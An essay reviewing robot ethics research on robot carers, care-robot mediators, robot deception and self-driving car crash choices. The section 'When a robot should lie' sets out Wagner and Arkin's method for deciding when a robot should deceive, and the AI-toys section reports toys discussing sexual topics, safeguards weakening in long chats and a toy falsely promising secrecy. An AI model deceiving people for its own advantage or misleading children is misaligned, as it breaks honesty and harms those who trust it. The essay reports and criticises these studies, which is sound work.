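In *Strange carers*, Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010) expected that a child with a part-time robot carer would still form her main attachments to people, and that the quality of the human care would probably determine how she developed. This is a strong reply to objections to part-time use, but it is less reassuring if the robot's presence leads her parents to spend less time with her.

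The roboticist Javier Movellan, who had worked on the QRIO study, thought that children older than nine months could discover a robot's limits within minutes. In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied that his own study had reported that toddlers came to treat QRIO more as a peer than as a toy. They are right to add that a child can become attached to a robot without thinking it is socially competent, since children also grow attached to blankets.

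The Sharkeys defended the extreme case as a deliberate method, much as an engineer may push a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. This is a sensible way to start, but working backwards requires evidence about children who spend one, three or six hours a day with a robot, and the Sharkeys had none. Following Bryson and others, they changed their view of how robot nannies would arrive and accepted that parents would probably buy a toy or a household helper and gradually leave it in charge for longer.

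### Older people and the loss of company

Noel and Amanda Sharkey were more hopeful about robots for older people. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), they listed six concerns: less human contact, feeling like an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and how much control an older person should have over the robot. But they thought careful use could make older people more independent.

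They cited much medical research to support the concern about reduced contact. Among 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social lives had shrunk since middle age were more likely to develop dementia. A five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago linked loneliness to Alzheimer's disease. Such studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, because people in the early stages of dementia may withdraw from company before they are diagnosed. The researchers also did not study robots. Whether a robot reduces contact depends on what the staff or family do with the time it saves.

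*In The Hands Of Machines* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) predicts that economic pressure will leave residents with less human contact. A nursing home that buys a cleaning robot will probably employ fewer cleaners, and a resident may lose the only person she talks to that morning. This is plausible for a home that is short of money, though the budget would be as much to blame as the robot.

People do not always provide good care either. *Granny and the robots* quotes a woman who found her husband close to tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A robot wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he asked would have spared him this. Some patients might prefer a machine for such intimate tasks, while others would rather keep the company of a nurse.

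How a care robot affects a patient depends largely on whether the patient or the staff control it. If a nurse uses a robot to lift a man without asking him, he may feel treated like an object. In a pilot reported in 2026, patients at a palliative care hospital tried robots that helped them eat. The robots could do little for people with severe mobility problems, but patients still reported a stronger sense of autonomy.

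Control is harder to grant to a person who is confused. The Sharkeys asked whether a robot should obey an old woman who tells it to throw her off the balcony. For everyday risks, they found a better model in a computerised flat that engineers had built for a man with dementia, which left him most of his freedom. It turned off the cooker if he left it on, but he could override this. If he went to the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and it alerted staff only if he went out anyway.

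Families may want more surveillance than their older relatives do. For example, a daughter may want to know if her mother has fallen, but the mother may not want her daughter to know what time she gets up. Jenkins and Draper (2015) discussed such tensions in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, drawing on the views of older people and their carers.

The evidence for robot pets was weaker than it looked. One study found that the robot dog AIBO reduced loneliness in care homes as much as a real dog did, but the comparison group received no visits. The Sharkeys suspected that a robot would look less impressive when compared with a person who came to chat. They also cited a Japanese care home whose residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month.

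A later trial partly confirmed their suspicion. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) compared Paro, a furry robot seal, with usual care and with the same seal switched off, among 415 people with dementia in Australia. Paro improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it was better than the switched-off seal only at engaging people's attention. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold, and an ordinary soft toy is cheaper and collects no data.

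### A robot that interrupts an argument

Arkin thought engineers could help protect dignity. Parkinson's disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so that a patient who is amused or grateful looks blank. Her caregiver may misread her and grow colder. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the ethical governor Arkin had designed for military robots to a small robot that sits with the patient and caregiver.

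The robot can help in two ways. One component estimates the patient's shame or embarrassment and the caregiver's empathy, and the robot responds with gestures if the empathy falls too far short. A second component, the intervening governor, handles more serious problems. It turns data from microphones, cameras and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat into logical statements, then checks them against six rules.

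| Problem | What triggers the rule | A typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | The patient stays well above her usual volume | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | The patient uses too many offensive words | The same |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver | The same |
| Withdrawal | The patient is silent for too long | A question or a joke |
| Leaving | The patient is out of her seat for too long | A request to come back |
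| Danger | The patient or caregiver is at risk | A request to stop |

Unlike the military governor, the care robot's governor has to choose what the robot says. If several rules apply, safety comes first, and the software picks a phrase and a gesture at random from the relevant set. It keeps a short history to avoid repeating a response that has just failed.

Five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behavior. Under Shim and Arkin's original wording, a caregiver can shout at the patient, swear or talk over her without triggering any rule, unless the situation counts as dangerous. This is a strange way to protect the weaker party's dignity. Arkin later described the system to Weng as responding when either person yells, which is a clear improvement.

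The rules could also make the robot respond wrongly. It measures the patient's usual volume in the first few minutes, so if she arrives angry, it will treat shouting as normal. Parkinson's often weakens the voice, and the robot may wrongly register this as withdrawal. The rules on anger draw partly on a manual for treating substance abuse, where a firm warning may be more suitable than it is here. And a patient who wants to leave may be defending her dignity, as the Sharkeys' concern about liberty suggests, so asking her to sit down again would favour the caregiver.

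An expert in occupational therapy reviewed the rules and warned that the robot's responses should not blame patients. Arkin's group then programmed a humanoid robot, filmed it intervening in staged scenes and showed the videos to people aged 60 or older. The researchers asked these viewers in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately, and used the answers to improve the rules, according to the project's web page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*. In early 2017 Arkin told Weng that no patients with Parkinson's had taken part yet.

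Researchers can use interviews like these to learn that a phrase sounds rude, but not to establish that the robot improves a relationship, because the viewers have not just had a robot interrupt their own argument. A better test would follow real couples for several months, some with the robot and some without, and ask both partners how respected they felt.

### When a robot should lie

Arkin also studied robots that deceive. Working with Alan Wagner at Georgia Tech, he adopted a definition of deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Arkin and colleagues explain the method with a robot that hides from an enemy in one of three corridors. The robot takes the left corridor but leaves muddy tracks leading to the centre one. The numbers below show the enemy's outcomes for searching each corridor.

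| Corridor searched | Real outcome | Outcome the enemy expects from the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −10 |
| Centre | −10 | 10 |
| Right | −10 | −10 |

The robot's own outcomes are the reverse, so it gains if the enemy searches the centre. Before it deceives anyone, the software calculates how much the robot's outcome depends on the other party's choice (*α*) and how far their interests agree (*β*). A situation warrants deception if

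*α* > *k*₁ and *β* < *k*₂,

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are thresholds set by the designer. The robot then uses its model of the other party to choose the false signal most likely to produce the belief it wants.

In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin tested this with two real robots playing hide-and-seek. The hider knocked over coloured markers on the way to one hiding place, then changed course and hid in another. It deceived the seeker in 15 of 20 trials (75%) and failed in the other five because it had not knocked over the right markers. The result is modest, since a seeker guessing at random among three places would have missed the hider about 67% of the time. The experiment showed that the method could work on physical robots, but the seeker always relied on the markers, and a person might learn not to.

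Arkin and colleagues thought deception might sometimes be morally necessary in care. A rescue robot might have to calm a panicking victim, and a patient with Alzheimer's might need to be deceived to receive proper treatment. But their formula identifies when a lie would be useful to the robot, not whether the lie would be right. Suppose a robot's goal is to get a woman to take her pills, and she refuses because they make her dizzy. The robot depends on her choice and their goals conflict, so the formula favours deception. A good nurse would ask her about the dizziness and call the doctor. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that the ethics needed much more study, and wanted professional societies to consider regulation before such robots became common.

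The Sharkeys were concerned that robots can deceive children without anyone saying anything false. A robot that giggles when a child pats its head, for example, may lead her to think that it likes her. They objected when such an illusion draws a child into a false relationship that replaces human care, or persuades her parents that the robot can meet her emotional needs. They did not object to harmless illusions, such as a puppet show that persuades small children that the puppets have minds.

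Sparrow took a stricter view of robot pets. He thought that people benefit from them only by deluding themselves, and that it is wrong to design a product that encourages this. *Granny and the robots* calls this view an oversimplification, since an old man may enjoy stroking a robot while knowing that it is a machine. He may also benefit because his grandchildren come to play with it.

A lie that gets a frightened man out of a burning building lasts minutes, and he would probably approve of it afterwards. But a child may believe for years that a robot loves her, and the company that benefits from her belief has little reason to correct it. Arkin's formula would not cover the child's case, because it evaluates the robot's choice of message in a particular situation, whereas the manufacturer made the important choice when it designed the robot. Doctors could ask patients in the early stages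 of dementia which deceptions they would accept later. A small child cannot give such consent, and her parents may also believe that the robot loves her.

### AI toys since 2025

In 2010 the Sharkeys expected robots to hold superficially convincing conversations with young children within five to ten years. It took somewhat longer, but companies now put language models in teddy bears. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several such toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. FoloToy's bear Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, discussed sexual topics in detail and explained where to find knives and matches. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access. The company withdrew the bear for a safety review but soon put it back on sale.

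The testers were adults who deliberately raised risky subjects, so their results do not measure how often a child would hear such things. But they also found that safeguards weakened in longer conversations, which is a serious fault in a toy that a child may talk to all afternoon.

The tests support the Sharkeys' worries about deception and privacy. Some toys acted dismayed when the tester wanted to leave. The robot Miko 3 told a tester that secrets were safe with it, although its maker's privacy policy allowed data to be shared with others. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys, alleging that its app had let another company collect children's locations without their parents' consent.

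Bryson was right that these products would arrive as toys, but too optimistic in expecting companies to undersell them, since some openly advertise them as companions or friends. The Sharkeys' main prediction, that near-exclusive robot care would cause attachment disorders, remains untested because few if any parents use a robot that way.

The best recent evidence about companionship comes from chatbots rather than robots. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it took place by voice or text, but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The finding is consistent with the Sharkeys' fear about lost human contact but doesn't confirm it, and it may not apply to young children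 with talking toys.

California now requires companies to remind children who use companion chatbots, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. The rule costs companies little and gives children accurate information, but it probably will not prevent attachment, since the children who met the MIT robots stayed friendly with them after seeing how they worked.

Attachment also gives the manufacturer a responsibility that the Sharkeys' list of issues leaves out. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that its $800 children's robot, Moxie, would stop working without the company's servers. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. A regulator could require any company that sells a child a robot friend to set aside enough money to keep it running, or to release the software so others can.

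## Programming self-driving cars for crashes

The makers of a self-driving car have to decide what it should do when somebody is about to get hurt. Lin took up this question in 2013, after a test drive in Google's prototype at Stanford, and it became his main work on civilian robots. He has since worked with Ford, Tesla and other carmakers. In Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, he complains that some carmakers deny that ethics is a real problem, although they make ethical judgements whenever they decide which objects a car will detect and how it will react.

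### A choice made at a desk

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) argues that a programmer cannot excuse a crash as a reflex, as a human driver can. If a driver swerves to avoid an animal and kills a family in the opposite lane, a prosecutor would probably not charge him, because he had only a second or two to react. A programmer may write the code behind the same swerve a year in advance, with plenty of time to think, so her choice is deliberate, and she and her employer owe the public reasons for it. IEEE Spectrum's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* makes a similar point about the law. Courts do not ask why a panicking driver did one thing rather than another, but they can reasonably ask this about a robot.

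Carmakers have to program how a car selects between crashes when it can't avoid one, because braking or handing control back to a person won't always work. Hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. Lin cites simulations in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to understand what was going on around them, while a typical accident allows one or two seconds.

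In one of Lin's examples, the car faces an ordinary choice. It is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it when it detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind. The car is programmed to avoid collisions when it safely can, so it turns right. This saves its passenger from whiplash, but the truck drives through the gap and kills two of the children.

Lin thinks this could look like premeditated homicide if the programmer foresaw it, and gross negligence if she did not. That is too harsh, because it blames her either way. A rule that avoids thousands of rear-end collisions and fails in one unusual case may be the best anyone could have written at the time. But his main claim still holds. Once somebody has pointed out the case, the company has to decide whether the car should check who is in front of it before it moves, and it can't excuse that decision as a panicked reaction.

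He also imagines a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus partly in its lane. If a collision gives each of *n* people a probability *p* of dying, and driving off the cliff would certainly kill the car's only passenger, the cliff leads to fewer expected deaths when

*np* > 1.

With 30 people in the two vehicles and a one-in-three chance of death, the collision would kill ten people on average, so the self-driving car should go over the cliff. If it instead meets a car with five people inside, and the chance of death is one in ten, the expected number of deaths is 0.6, so the self-driving car should stay on the road.

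Lin is concerned more with consent than with the number of lives saved. A driver may nobly choose to die for a bus full of children, but it is different if her car is programmed to sacrifice her and she never knew that it might. He therefore wants companies to explain such policies before they sell the cars. In Stanford CIS's *Should a Driverless Car Decide Who Lives or Dies?*, he says he would not want his car to sacrifice him to save one or two others, but would not want it to value his life above any number of lives either. This is a common and reasonable view, but a programmer would still need to know how many lives should outweigh his.

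### The motorcyclist with the helmet

In Lin's best-known case, which the transport researcher Noah Goodall also discussed, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The car's passengers are equally safe either way. If the software minimises injury, it will steer into the rider with the helmet, because she is more likely to survive.

Lin argues that a car programmed to hit riders with helmets rather than those without would penalise people for being careful. He adds that some riders might leave their helmets at home to avoid becoming targets, and that buyers might avoid Volvos if other cars were programmed to hit them because they are sturdy. He compares such software to a targeting algorithm, since it systematically selects one kind of person or vehicle to hit.

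Suppose, for illustration, that a rider with a helmet dies in 40% of these collisions and a rider without one in 80%.

| Rule | Risk to rider with helmet | Risk to rider without helmet | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise injury | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Choose at random | 20% | 40% | 0.6 |

The helmet puts its owner in danger under the first rule. Under the second, it halves her risk, as a helmet should, but more people die overall. Robohub reported a poll on this case in which participants preferred to leave the choice to chance. Lin finds random choice troubling too, because it ignores reasons that might favour one person over another.

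The worry that such programming would discourage helmet use is weak. Motorcyclists crash in so many other ways that no sensible rider would give up a helmet because of such a rare collision. The fairness objection is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on how often these collisions happen. A carmaker could meet it by ignoring helmets and basing the choice on other factors, such as how much the car could slow down before hitting each rider. This might lead to a death that could have been avoided in a very rare crash, but the car would not choose to hit a rider because she wore a helmet.

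### Letting owners decide

Carmakers that don't want to make such choices could give each car an "ethics setting" and let its owner choose. One owner might tell the car to protect her whatever the harm to others, and another to minimise harm to everyone. In *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014), Lin says he thinks this is a mistake, though he cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide.

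Lin argues that the setting would not protect the company, because the company would still have written every option. If owners could choose to save men before women, or rich people before poor ones, a victim could sue the manufacturer for offering that choice. To Lin, an option to value one's own life above 20 strangers is not so different. The setting also would not make the moral problem easier, since it only passes the problem to a customer who has probably thought about it less than the engineers have.

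Lin suggests that an owner who chooses to protect herself has premeditated the harm to whoever her car hits, which is the difference between manslaughter and murder. This doesn't fit well with his view in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article for *The Atlantic*, that intending a death seems worse than merely foreseeing it. An owner who selects "protect me" does not want anyone to die. Nobody calls people murderers for buying heavy SUVs that protect their families at some risk to everyone else.

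Owners' choices affect one another, which is a better reason to refuse the setting. In the same survey, 64% would let a child die to save themselves. *Mandatory Ethics Settings for the Greater Good* quotes a study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 when they imagined it sacrificing them and a family member for the greater good. If everyone chooses self-protection, each person is a little safer inside a car and in more danger on foot. A common rule could make them all safer, but no single buyer has much reason to choose it. Lin would accept regulation if the industry couldn't agree on standards, and also mentions limiting manufacturers' liability by law, as the United States does for vaccine makers.

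Such questions take up the opening chapters of *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), a collection that Lin edited with Abney and the philosopher Ryan Jenkins. The first *Robot Ethics* was mostly about war, care and companionship, while the new one put cars first and added more on artificial intelligence. Jason Millar wrote about ethics settings. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim asked what a programmer should do if she doesn't know which moral theory is right, and proposed weighing each option by how likely the theories are to be true. This reflects her uncertainty more honestly than picking one theory would, but she would still have to decide how bad a death is on one theory compared with a broken duty on another.

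Jeffrey Gurney, a lawyer, proposed that courts treat the manufacturer as the driver and ask whether a reasonable driver would have crashed. That would make it easier for victims to bring a case, since they would not have to find the fault in the software. Applied literally, though, it would also let the company excuse a crash as a reflex, as a human driver can, and Lin thinks the company has lost that excuse.

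### Why obeying traffic law is not enough

A carmaker could avoid much of this by programming the car to follow the highway code, much as Arkin programmed his robots to follow the laws of war. Lin objects with the example of a small tree branch sticking out into the road. A human driver would check for traffic and cross the double yellow line to get round it, but a car programmed never to cross the line may stop suddenly and be hit from behind. Lin also thinks a driver may be right to exceed the speed limit in an emergency.

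Something like the branch case happened near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a routing error sent a driverless taxi onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use. The taxi followed a cautious rule and stopped, but in a dangerous place, the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

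This supports Lin's claim that obedience and caution are not always safe, but it is a poor argument for letting cars break the law whenever they calculate that this would help. Speeding kills many people who thought they had a good reason to speed. A company could instead list the exceptions it wants, such as crossing a line at low speed when the opposite lane is clear, and ask the regulator to approve them.

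### Are the dilemmas too rare to matter?

Many engineers find these dilemmas beside the point, because a car almost never has to choose between two people and a company that spends its time on dilemmas about motorcyclists' helmets may neglect its brakes. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that the dilemmas misrepresent how the cars work. The title refers to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. The person at the switch knows exactly what will happen, whereas a car has only overlapping probabilities about what is in front of it and where that object will go next, which it revises many times a second.

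Lin replies that scientists have sent spiders into space to see how weak gravity affects their webs, and nobody objects that spiders don't live in space. An artificial case can isolate a moral principle just as an experiment isolates a cause. The helmet case holds everything else equal and shows that minimising injury can be unfair. Lin also argues that programmers have to give a car some instruction for every situation they can foresee, however unlikely.

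A principle that holds in an isolated thought experiment may matter little on a real road. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that researchers misuse thought experiments when they use moral dilemmas to validate algorithms. Whether a car gives the popular answer to 50 trolley problems does not test how it will behave on an ordinary trip. This is a good objection to using the dilemmas as tests, but Lin mostly uses them to start an argument. In Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*, he concedes that the trolley problem's fame can keep people from considering a wider range of ethical questions.

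The same principles also apply to the routine choices that cars make. A car overtaking a cyclist has to balance the room it leaves her against its distance from oncoming traffic, and every few centimetres shifts a little risk from one person to another. Another choice is whether to pass closer to a cyclist who is wearing a helmet. In 2007 the psychologist Ian Walker reported that human drivers passed closer to him when he wore one, although other researchers disputed how much this mattered. A car that learned from human drivers could pick up the habit without anyone choosing it.

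Lin's case of the truck approaching from behind is also less far-fetched than the others. Understanding AI's reporters examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. In 24 of them another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo at a stop sign or traffic light, and in six the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. An engineer might well want to program the car to dodge, and would then need to consider who was crossing in front of it.

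### Forty million answers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) surveyed the public in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their website showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. The website collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

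Visitors' strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They chose to spare young characters over old ones about three times in four, a difference of 49 percentage points in the probability of being spared. They showed weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern group of mostly Latin American countries. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

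The visitors chose to take part, so they might not represent their countries, as Awad and colleagues acknowledged. The dilemmas also assumed that the car knew everyone's age and exactly who would die. Visitors could not ask the car to treat both groups equally or to choose between them at random, so the study may overstate how willing people are to rank lives.

A representative sample would fix only the first of these problems, and even a perfect poll could not show that the majority is right. If the result is a reason to spare children, it is also some reason to spare executives before homeless people, which few people would defend publicly. Lin argues that choosing between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman by age is discriminatory, and points out that the IEEE's code of ethics forbids its members to discriminate by age. Paulo and Möck (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral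 Preferences*, still see a place for such evidence in regulation. Governments can certainly use it to learn which rules they will have to explain. Awad and colleagues expected a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child under a rule that ignored age.

Germany adopted such a rule anyway. In June 2017 the government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, published 20 rules. The ninth strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany added a ban on weighing personal characteristics to its road traffic law in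 2021.

The commission's rule settles the case of the girl and the grandmother but not that of the motorcyclists. A helmet is hardly a personal feature like age or gender, and hitting the rider who wears one could count as reducing injuries. The commission also thought that no one could standardise real dilemmas or program an ethically unquestionable answer to them. It preferred cars that drive defensively enough to avoid them. That is good advice, but programmers must still decide what a car should do when it can't avoid a dilemma.

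### How the cars compare with human drivers

The commission would license automated cars only if they caused less harm than human drivers. Nobody could check this on the road in 2013, but good figures now exist for one company, Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that gave Lin his test drive.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table uses Waymo's own figures to compare the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

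| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |

Waymo built the figures for human drivers from police reports and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Because many crashes go unreported, it also assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes were missing from the police records. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

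IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also offers independent support, from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The researchers counted only the crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 that an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

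Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo has driven, and a difference of one or two could easily be luck. Waymo says it has too few miles to test this. Some people have died in crashes involving its cars, including a motorcyclist in Arizona who hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. However, the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in the fatal crashes it reviewed.

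Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's cars with an average driver, who may be distracted or have an old car without automatic braking. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers. The study addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted or drunk drivers. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, and nobody has good figures for how far such people drive. But the average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because the taxis mostly replace ordinary trips by ordinary drivers.

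The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities where Waymo now operates. It does not cover driving in snow, which these cities seldom or never get, or other companies' cars. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate how often their cars crash.

### Who bears the risk that remains

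Lin saw a difficulty even if self-driving cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths. In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013), he argued that some of the 16,000 people who still died would otherwise have lived. The cars might, for example, save 20,000 people and kill 4,000 others. He thought people would accept this more readily than a change that saved all 32,000 but killed 31,000 others, although that too would save lives on balance.

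This objection matters less as the cars get safer, because there can be fewer new victims for each person saved. If deaths fall by a share *r*, the remaining deaths are 1 − *r* of the old total. Even if every remaining victim is a new one, there are at most 1 − *r* new victims for each person saved. In Lin's extreme case, *r* is 1/32 and the exchange could be almost one for one. If injury crashes fall by 82%, as Waymo estimates, there is less than one new crash for every five avoided.

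Lin also defended exchanging one set of victims for another. He argued that road deaths already fall on people more or less at random and nobody has a right to be spared bad luck, so it wrongs no one if the bad luck falls on somebody else. This is persuasive as long as the new victims are also random, but it fails if the software selects them, as it would if it steered towards people wearing helmets. A company cannot justify such a rule by citing the total number of lives saved, because it could save nearly as many without the rule.

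A fall in total deaths can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another, as with robot patrols that save soldiers but kill more civilians. Self-driving cars could halve a city's road deaths by protecting their passengers and still put pedestrians, who did not buy the cars, in more danger than before. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Lin suggests that whoever introduces a risk to society should perhaps bear the brunt of it. The German commission similarly wrote that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

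Waymo's figures show no such shift so far. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists, more than injury crashes overall. That answers Lin's question for one fleet. But the result depends on how Waymo chose to build its cars, and another company could sell a car that protects its buyer first. A regulator could detect this by requiring every company to publish its mileage and the number of injuries to each kind of road user, instead of a single total.
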